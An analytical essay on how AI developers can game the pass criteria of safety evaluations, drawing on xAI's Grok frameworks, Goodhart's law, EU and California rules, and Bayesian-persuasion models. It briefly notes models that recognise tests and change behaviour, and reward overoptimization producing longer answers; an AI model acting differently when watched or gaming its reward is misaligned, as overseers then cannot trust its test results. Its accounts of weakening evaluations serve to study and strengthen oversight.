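# Gaming of AI evaluation thresholds when the developer helps set the pass criteria

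## What a pass criterion is and what it means to game one

AI developers test their models to find out, for example, whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether it lies under pressure. A pass criterion is the rule for which test scores are acceptable, and without one a score settles nothing. The criterion specifies what to score, the threshold for passing, how to run the test, and how to use the result to reach a decision. The model's developer often helps write it. Gaming a pass criterion means meeting it without giving the model the property the test is meant to measure. This can be deliberate, or it can result from many small choices that each favor the developer.

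xAI, the company behind the Grok models, offers a compact example. On 20 August 2025 it published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which risks call for which safeguards. In it xAI (2025) set two acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it would accept a model's remaining risk and deploy it. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pushes it to lie. Test scores came out the same day. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of a broad set of harmful requests and lied on 43 percent of MASK. The model had been on the market for over a month, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, makes clear.

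So the developer proposed the limits when it was in a position to know roughly how its model scored, and on MASK the model passed. Whether it passed on restricted queries is less clear, because the broad set of harmful requests is a different set. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not said whether it met the 1-in-20 limit, and called the thresholds "near-meaningless". None of this proves that xAI fitted the limits to the scores. It could have, and an outsider has no way to tell. (The example is also a little dated: xAI (2026) issued a newer framework in June 2026.)

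### The six parts

The value of a pass depends on the property being tested, the criterion and the judge. The criterion consists of the measure, the threshold, the test conditions and the decision rule.

The property is what people want to know about the model, in this case whether Grok would give real help to someone who wants a weapon of mass destruction. xAI's framework focuses on requests that carry a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and on five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Any such list has to leave something out, but a developer that helps define the property can define it narrowly, and no later step will test what it excluded.

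The measure is the quantity that stands in for the property. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful chat requests but complied with 14 percent of those on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for models that can use tools. It would have failed a 1-in-20 limit on AgentHarm. Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported answer rates of 7 and 5 percent on the broad refusal set for the model's two modes. Neither figure broke the limit, which covers only the restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI built that narrower set with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, which gives some protection against xAI choosing questions that favor its own model.

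A developer can game a threshold by setting it just beyond its model's known score. A model that lies on 49 percent of MASK passes xAI's criterion. An earlier version of the framework, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), had only a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", as the threshold for a test of practical virology. Next to the placeholder, it listed the average scores of expert virologists, 22.1 percent, and of the best models at the time, 35.4 percent. An author would want those reference scores whether they were setting the threshold conscientiously or looking for one that was easy to meet.

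Test conditions are the details of how a test runs, such as the model's version, instructions, tools and number of attempts. xAI found that Grok 4 gave far fewer harmful answers when the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, included its refusal policy. An instruction to be honest also lowered its rate of lying. These instructions protect users who get the same prompt, but the scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves with a different one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of that later model received an early checkpoint, a saved state from before the model was finished. Their findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

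The decision rule specifies what action follows from the scores, and developers tend to leave it vague. "Less than 1 out of 20" does not specify whether the rate is an average over all topics or must hold for the worst one, whether one run is enough, or what happens after a fail. If the developer may adjust the model and test again until it passes, the criterion is much easier to meet than it looks.

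Finally, someone has to judge the result. xAI ran its own refusal tests, had another AI model grade the answers, and published the result. Bringing in an outside assessor to run or check the evaluation does not remove the developer's influence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. They want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, rather than validate an approach the company has already picked, as usually happens.

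### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and psychologists encountered the underlying problem half a century ago. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use monetary targets to guide policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls in a passage that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a throwaway remark, based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good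 measure."

Goodhart also remarked that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success. Similarly, if a developer and an assessor set a criterion together, both may prefer to see a pass.

The psychologist Donald Campbell approached the problem through the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell (1976), reprinted as Campbell (2011), sets out what he called two pessimistic laws. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. He gave the example of votes and census figures in Chicago, which had elaborate precautions for the vote and few for the census. People still trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes.

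His clearest case, which is close to AI testing, comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover this. They had met the pass criterion as written, and they defended themselves by pointing to the agreement, which defined the goal as better scores on that one test.

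Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. They start with a simple pass criterion, in which a regulator cannot observe the goal G and so accepts anything whose measure M reaches some threshold c.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky errors. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the top scorer has partly selected for luck. No choice of measure fully removes this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to correct for, because one can estimate the error and discount the score. The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes M to values where its usual relationship to G no longer holds. A wind gauge predicts storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's maximum reading.

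The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something that affects it, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that learns that good answers are often long, and then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, another party exploits the measure to serve its own goals. The usual illustration, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial.

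*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both points seem fair. Still, the regressional variant is worth keeping for pass criteria because it inflates scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. The adversarial category does need to be divided for this subject. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, the agent acts after seeing which metric the regulator has chosen, but a developer that helps write the criterion can also act earlier, by influencing the choice.

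Optimizing for a measure doesn't always make it useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simple case where the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are rare, optimizing does little damage and a high score still indicates a good result. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scorers. A criterion that the developer has influenced may therefore still carry information, and how much depends on the kind of error it allows.

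### Gaming, fraud, negotiation and error

Suppose a model answers 8 percent of a set of dangerous queries, and the limit is 5 percent. The reported figure could fall to 4 percent in at least four ways.

The developer can commit fraud by recording 4 when the result was 8. It can game the test by training the model to refuse the test queries while still answering similar ones. It can negotiate in good faith by arguing openly that the test set should exclude anything a search engine can find. xAI's framework makes such an exception for readily available information. Someone can also make a mistake, such as writing a grading script that counts partial answers as refusals.

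Honest negotiation often improves a criterion, because the developer usually knows the model best. But if the argument about search engines was wrong, and the danger came from how the model combined scattered facts, then all four routes have the same result. The recorded rate is 4 percent, but the released model still helps with about 8 percent of the dangerous requests. The developer's good intentions don't make people downstream any safer, which is why gaming is defined by what happens to the property, regardless of motive.

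Motive still matters for blame and for remedies. Penalties for false statements deter fraud but do nothing about a badly placed threshold. Mistakes are also common enough that a wrong number is only weak evidence of misconduct. For example, xAI released its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and published corrected results for several tests, including MASK, five days later. Texarkana falls between the categories because the contractors negotiated a criterion openly, then gamed it and argued that the negotiation had made the gaming legitimate.

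Gaming by a developer is a separate problem from a model behaving differently when tested. A model that can recognise a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, even if its developer has done everything properly.

### Two directions of test

How a developer can game a test depends on the kind of test. A dangerous-capability test asks what a model could do for someone who means harm, and the reassuring result is a low score. On the virology test from xAI's draft, Grok 4 got 60 percent of the text-only questions right in one version and 71 percent in another, far above the experts' average. xAI adds that such a score shows greater ability to enable weapons development, but not necessarily greater risk. If a criterion ties extra safeguards to a high score, the developer gains from weak elicitation, meaning that testers put little effort into drawing out the model's full ability through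 better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers can get a low score without falsifying anything if they stop trying early. Campbell reports rumours of the same trick in schools, where staff were said to give the first test in a way that kept scores low so that later gains would look larger.

In a safeguard or honesty test, by contrast, the model passes by performing well, either by refusing dangerous requests or by sticking to what it believes. The developer therefore gains from extra effort aimed at the test itself. It can train the model on the test's questions, or on close copies, until the model handles those and little else. On a capability test, the same training would raise the score and hurt the developer's case.

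An assessor therefore has to look for too little effort in a capability test and too much effort of the wrong kind in a safeguard test. The two tests can also distort each other's results. If the safeguards stay on during a capability test, the model will refuse some questions, the refusals will count as wrong answers, and a dangerous model will appear to lack dangerous knowledge. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before running its capability tests.

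## How developers take part in writing AI pass criteria

xAI wrote its own limits, ran its own refusal tests and decided for itself whether to release Grok 4. That is close to the normal arrangement. In late 2026 AI developers work under their own company policies, a European code of practice, a handful of American state laws and a voluntary accord with the White House. Under all of them the developer writes most of the pass criterion. The regimes differ mainly in how much they prescribe about its form, who gets to see it, and what happens to a developer that breaks it.

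| Regime | Who writes the measure | Who sets the threshold | Who runs the test | Who decides | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Company leaders, occasionally the board | Whatever the company promised, usually more safeguards or a delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, for at least four risks that the Code names | Developer, which must make it measurable and justify it | Developer and outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Developer, with the Commission able to step in | Developer must hold back or fix the model and reassess it; the Commission can fine |
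| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must describe how it uses third parties | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework provides; up to $1 million for breaking that framework |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer, with outside auditors or evaluators checking its controls | Developer, under a board committee | Internal teams deal with the problem; no legal penalty |

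### Company frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had written one by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the texts.

Most of the frameworks follow the same logic. The company names a kind of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes the ability a model would need to make that harm much easier to cause. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, and if the safeguards aren't good enough, it doesn't release the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds of this kind, and nine contain conditions for stopping a deployment. Only seven commit the company to drawing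 out a model's full ability during tests, which leaves the other five companies free to stop testing before they have done so.

Developers mostly write their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons in late 2025 was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was a model that could give a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft also wrote of "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. xAI and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, were exceptions that relied much more on numerical benchmarks.

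A test score can't be compared directly with a phrase like "meaningful help", so someone at the company has to decide which score on which test counts as meaningful. The developer in effect sets the threshold twice, first as a phrase in its framework and later as the number that determines whether the model passes. An outsider who reads only the framework has not seen that number and may not know when the company chose it.

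Company leaders usually make the final decision as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the same twelve documents for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and found that OpenAI's leadership could accept the remaining risk, although its board could reverse the decision. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee decides. Some companies gave outsiders a role. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised roughly yearly external reviews of procedure, but not of the substance of the outcomes.

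This section describes the promises as they stood in late 2025. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework at any time, and Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what developers' pass criteria must look like. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a company can sign a code of practice to show that it meets them. In that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks. Independent experts led the drafting and revised the text over several rounds, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. Developers therefore had some influence on the rules before they began writing their own criteria.

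A company that signs must write a framework with "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that serve as thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin, partly in case its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. This closes one gap in voluntary frameworks such as Meta's, which covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

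But the Code lets developers decide where to set the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply, sets its sample tier for cyberattacks at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. According to a note in the template, the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and developers may adopt others. A company could write forty hours instead of eight, which would make the tier much harder to reach but just as measurable. Whether that tier was accepted would depend on how closely someone examined the justification.

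The developer runs the tests, and independent outside evaluators must normally run some too, with two exemptions. The first covers a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, which means roughly that it scores no higher on quick benchmarks and opens no new route to harm. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can be the reference, even though it never went through the Code's own assessment, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second covers a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that uses this second exemption must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Both exemptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether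 it qualifies for them.

The developer also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it finds the risk too high, it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code does not limit how many times the developer may repeat it.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, makes this different from a company marking its own work. A signatory must give the office its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time it releases a model, it must normally also submit a report with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

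The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that declines to sign the Code can still be fined, because the fines enforce the Act and the Code is one way of complying with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2027 as the compliance deadline for models released before August 2025.

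The AI Office's ability to challenge a badly placed tier depends partly on its staff. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's final text, the experts who chaired the drafting said they wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody in the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. A fine of 3 percent of turnover is a serious threat only if someone at the Office can tell a good justification from a bad one. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond what the industry was doing. That seems right about the process, but the standard still allows a wide choice of thresholds.

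### State laws and the White House accord

California's *SB 53* prescribes much less about content. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and comply with a framework they write themselves, describing how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds they use to spot dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, and their use of third parties to assess risk. The act sets no thresholds for test scores.

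The act does fix one part of the property by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The casualty threshold is stricter than the 100 deaths in xAI's August 2025 framework. Like that framework, the act makes an exception for publicly accessible information.

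A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes false statements about it, or fails to report serious incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A failed test has consequences only if the company's framework sets them. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

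SB 53 was designed to be lighter than the broader bill that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. The law firm note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes the new act as an attempt to reach similar goals through transparency and reporting. Legislators then made the bill lighter still. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check each company against its own protocols, but the enacted text does not. Another analysis by the committee records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It also lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

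New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same broad pattern: large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can penalise them. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, provided for state-designated private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, as drafted the same year, provided for a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. An audit can check whether a company applied its threshold correctly, or whether the threshold itself was good enough. The version of SB 53 that included audits covered only the first.

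The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The companies that signed it agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. Internal teams handle problems, and an independent committee of the board oversees them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments or what makes them independent, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigor. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection holds, and it also applies to the pass criteria. An outside opinion that a company's controls work means little without a definition of what counts as working, and under the accord the company writes that definition.

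### What twelve companies promised

If nearly every regime depends on what developers write, the quality of those documents matters. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may"). One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent between companies.

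The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8 percent. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately high, since other industries had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from the existing frameworks would have scored 51 percent, which is a fairer comparison because it reflects what AI companies have already shown to be possible.

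Among the results relevant to pass criteria, companies scored lowest on risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. A full statement of risk tolerance combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, for example "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people". Without one, nobody can work out whether a threshold is strict enough. Every company scored below 25 percent. Meta got 22, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and nearly all the others were under 10. Several companies described the harms they wanted to avoid. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company gave a probability of harm that it would tolerate.

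Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. None scored above 10 percent for stating numerically how well safeguards must work, and Stelling and colleagues write that no company did this. That claim seems too strong, given xAI's 1-in-20 limit on restricted queries.

The scores measure documents, so a company with careful internal practices but a short framework will do badly, while one that ignores its own well-written framework will do well. The method also can't detect when a clearly stated threshold is far too high. These limits help explain why other rankings disagree. Meta (21 percent) finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 percent) here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI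 helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The exact scores are weak evidence, but the finding about risk tolerance is more reliable because readers can check whether a document contains a probability.

### Why a vague promise is safer to make

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but doesn't specify what the framework must promise. For example, a company could promise not to deploy any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of weapons-planning tasks. It could instead promise "appropriate safeguards" for any model that gives "meaningful uplift", or set the limit at 80 percent, which none of its models is close to reaching.

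Suppose the company's next model completes 25 percent of the tasks and the company releases it with its usual safeguards. Under the first sentence, the Attorney General would have a simple case. Under the second, the two sides would argue about two adjectives. Under the third, the company would not be in breach. All three sentences describe a threshold, as the act requires, but a company that writes the first, which is the most useful, is the most exposed to a penalty.

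The expected penalty for a promise is, roughly,

chance of breaking it × chance that the state can prove the breach × size of the penalty.

A developer can lower its expected penalty by making loose promises, which it is less likely to breach, or vague ones, whose breach is harder to prove. With invented figures of a 30 percent chance of breach, an 80 percent chance of proof and a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $240,000. If vague wording cuts the chance of proof to 10 percent, the expected penalty falls to $30,000. SB 53 offers no legal reward for being precise.

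The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the full duties cover, so it is unlikely to determine how any company drafts its framework. Legal costs, bad publicity and the use of a proven breach in other lawsuits probably matter more. Cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million therefore made it cheaper to break a promise, but also slightly reduced the reason to avoid making a clear one.

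There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. They were vague before it took effect in January 2026, and uncertainty about how to measure the risks is enough to explain much of the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that such exposure is the point of having frameworks. One of their results is consistent with an incentive to avoid detailed commitments. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was a company outside the five that lead in model capability. These companies may have written better passages, but a strict promise about very dangerous models is also easier to make if a company isn't about to build one. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar possibility.

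A developer can also weaken a commitment by tying it to what its rivals do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so it stops applying once another company's model can do the same. The late-2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to weigh risk against competitors' conduct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this on the reasonable ground that a fixed threshold can put a careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer if a careless one goes ahead. But when several companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lapse lowers the standard for the rest.

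The European rules change the incentive but don't remove it. A tier described only as "meaningful uplift" would struggle to meet the requirement that tiers be measurable, so vagueness is less attractive. But a measurable tier can still be loose, so a developer that wants room to manoeuvre under the Code would do best to choose a precise tier that its models won't reach soon and justify it at length. The AI Office can reject that justification, and the Code must be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. The potential fine is also much larger, at 3 percent of turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

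### The case for letting developers take part

The most obvious problem with excluding developers is that evaluators would lack information and access they need. A good capability test requires the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about its training data and instructions, past test results, and sometimes access to its internal workings, all of which only the developer has. The European Commission's text requires signatories to give these to their evaluators as appropriate, and suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Developers' engineers are also most likely to notice when a low score comes from a broken tool or a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

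Rules also go out of date. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. When legislators chose that threshold, a handful of models exceeded it. By the time the Code was ready, its chairs were citing estimates that hundreds of models would do so within a few years, though they had written the chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other tests. To guard against the same problem, SB 53 requires a state agency to review its main definitions every year. A score on a biology test would probably make a worse statutory threshold than computing power, which is at least easy to count, because a test can become too easy or leak into training data long before a legislature replaces it.

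A regulator might also choose a bad test to begin with. Microsoft gave a similar reason for keeping its thresholds qualitative, saying that the science of assessing these risks is young and that a company needs flexibility across different models and uses. The 65-criteria assessment offers some support for this. In risk analysis, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, even the combined best practice of all twelve companies scored only 28 percent, compared with 75 percent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow much of their governance from banking or aviation, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a regulator has no established method to copy, and letting companies try different approaches is a way of finding out what works. This argument is weaker when companies don't publish enough for anyone to compare the results.

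These are good arguments for having developers help with the measure and the test conditions, but much weaker ones for letting them set the threshold or make the final decision. Knowing a model well helps developers judge what it can do, but it gives them no special standing to decide how much danger other people should accept. They also have a financial stake in that decision.

The two questions aren't entirely separate, because turning a tolerable level of risk into a test score requires knowing how scores relate to real harm, and the developer may know more about that than anyone. The developer could still provide that knowledge as evidence and leave the choice to someone else. The twelve frameworks show little sign of even a modest version of this. No company documented how it arrived at its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for seeking outside guidance or public input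 on its tolerance, because it drew on research and information from industry forums, and almost every other company scored zero.

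## Why influence over a test weakens what a pass shows

When a model passes a test, people become more confident that it has the property they care about. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | property) ÷ P(pass | no property)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports the claim that a model has the property being tested. It is the chance that a model with the property passes, divided by the chance that a model without it passes. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to be safe as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 90 percent of safe models pass and 10 percent of unsafe ones do, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a pass raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If 60 percent of unsafe models pass, the ratio is only 1.5, and a pass should leave that person just 60 percent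 confident that the model is safe.

A developer's influence weakens a pass as evidence of safety when it makes unsafe models more likely to pass. Training on the test questions can do this in a refusal test, and so can stopping elicitation early in a dangerous-capability test. But influence can also make a pass stronger evidence. If a broken grading script fails a fifth of safe models and the developer's engineers fix it, the share of safe models that pass rises from 80% to 100%, and a pass becomes slightly stronger evidence as long as unsafe models still fail as often.

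So readers need to know how far the developer's influence moved each of the two chances, not just that the developer had influence. Outsiders can rarely measure this. Economists have studied similar problems in courts, car emissions and drug approval, and their models give some idea of how large the effect can be. These models need adapting for AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that there is a lot of room for game-theoretic work on AI evaluations, but warns that they may differ from other kinds of evaluation.

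### A test designed to pass as many models as possible

Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and a regulator approves a model if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The regulator would reject every model without a test and approve only the 30 safe ones with a test that is always right. Now suppose the developer designs the test to get as many approvals as it can.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, solved this problem for a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and a judge who decides whether to convict. With the developer as prosecutor and the regulator as judge, the developer's best test passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator then approves 60 models, half of them unsafe.

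The regulator knows how the developer built the test and why, and it reasons correctly. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7/3, which turns odds of 3 to 7 that a model is safe into odds of 1 to 1, exactly the 50 percent the regulator requires. If the developer had let one more unsafe model through, a passing model would have been slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe, and the regulator would have rejected every model that passed.

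The regulator gets no benefit from this test. With it, the regulator makes the right decision about 70 models, approving 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. Rejecting every model without testing would also have been right for 70. Only the developer benefits, getting 60 approvals instead of none.

The test also looks like a real check, because it fails 40 percent of models and every model that fails is unsafe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) shows how little an outsider can learn from such a rate, using the example of a court that convicts 40 percent of defendants. Only 20 percent of defendants were guilty if prosecutors designed every investigation to win as many convictions as possible, but 40 percent were if the investigations always found the truth. A pass rate for AI models is ambiguous in the same way.

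How many unsafe models the developer can get approved depends on how confident the regulator wants to be that a model is safe. A regulator that required 90 percent confidence would approve only about 3 unsafe models along with the 30 safe ones, which is one reason to favor stricter decision rules. The number also depends on what the regulator would do without a test. If it already thought 60 percent of models were safe, it would approve them all untested, and the developer would do best to offer no informative test.

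Several of the model's assumptions only partly fit AI. It assumes that both sides start with the same belief, 30 percent, and that neither knows which AI models are safe. In practice, a developer knows much more about its own AI model than the other side does, and it may also be more optimistic. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies what happens when the two sides start from different beliefs.

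In this example, the developer can also choose any test, including one that passes exactly 3/7 of unsafe models. No real AI developer has such fine control, so 60 approvals is better read as a ceiling. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would win the developer more approvals. But the ceiling holds only if the regulator understands the test. If the regulator mistook it for a fully accurate one, the developer could pass all 100 models.

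Finally, the developer has to report the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where researchers must register a design before collecting data, as they must for drug trials. AI developers can often run a test before anyone outside knows its design. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an interested party can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice, and readers can't tell when this has happened. Suppose the same 100 models take a perfectly accurate test, and the developer can turn a random 10 percent of the reports into passes. Then 7 unsafe models pass with the 30 safe ones, and a passing model is 81 percent likely to be safe. If the developer can replace 3/7 of the reports, the figure falls to 50 percent, the same as if it had designed the test. If it can replace more than that, the regulator should ignore passes.

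AI developers mostly make their own release decisions, so the regulator in these examples stands for anyone who relies on a pass, such as a customer or an official at the EU's AI Office deciding whether to intervene.

### Five tries or a looser limit

A developer can get a similar effect without designing a clever test. Suppose a model is allowed to give harmful answers to at most 5 percent of dangerous prompts, and the test uses 200 prompts, so the model passes with 10 or fewer harmful answers. Its true rate is 6 percent, so it ought to fail.

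The model gives 12 harmful answers on average, but the number varies with the choice of prompts and with randomness in the model's replies. If each prompt independently has a 6 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, the model passes about 34 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the best result, the chance that at least one run passes is 1 − 0.659⁵, or about 88 percent. If the developer instead tests the model once but persuades the assessor to accept a limit of 8 percent, the model can pass with up to 16 harmful answers, and its chance of passing is about 91 percent.

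We can see how this affects the evidence by comparing the model with a better one that has a true rate of 3 percent, starting from even odds between the two.

| Procedure | 3% model passes | 6% model passes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass that it is the 3% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try, 5% limit | 96% | 34% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Best of five independent tries, 5% limit | almost 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
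| One try, 8% limit | almost 100% | 91% | 1.1 | 52% |

Even a single try at the original limit is fairly weak evidence, because 200 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish 6 percent from 5 percent. With five tries or a looser limit, the test barely distinguishes these two models.

The 88 percent is an upper limit for retries that change nothing about the model or the test. Real retries are correlated because they often reuse the same prompts, and a model that answers a prompt harmfully once will probably do so again. If all five runs gave identical answers, the chance of passing would still be 34 percent, so the true figure lies between 34 and 88 percent. But if the developer adjusts the model or its instructions after each failure, the chance of a pass could be higher than 88 percent.

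Retries weaken the evidence from a pass about as much as a looser limit does, but they are harder to spot. Anyone who reads the criterion can see the 8 percent limit, but only the developer knows about the four discarded runs unless it discloses them. An assessor who knew there had been five independent runs could require the best one to have no more than 7 harmful answers, which would bring the 6 percent model's chance of passing back to about 35 percent.

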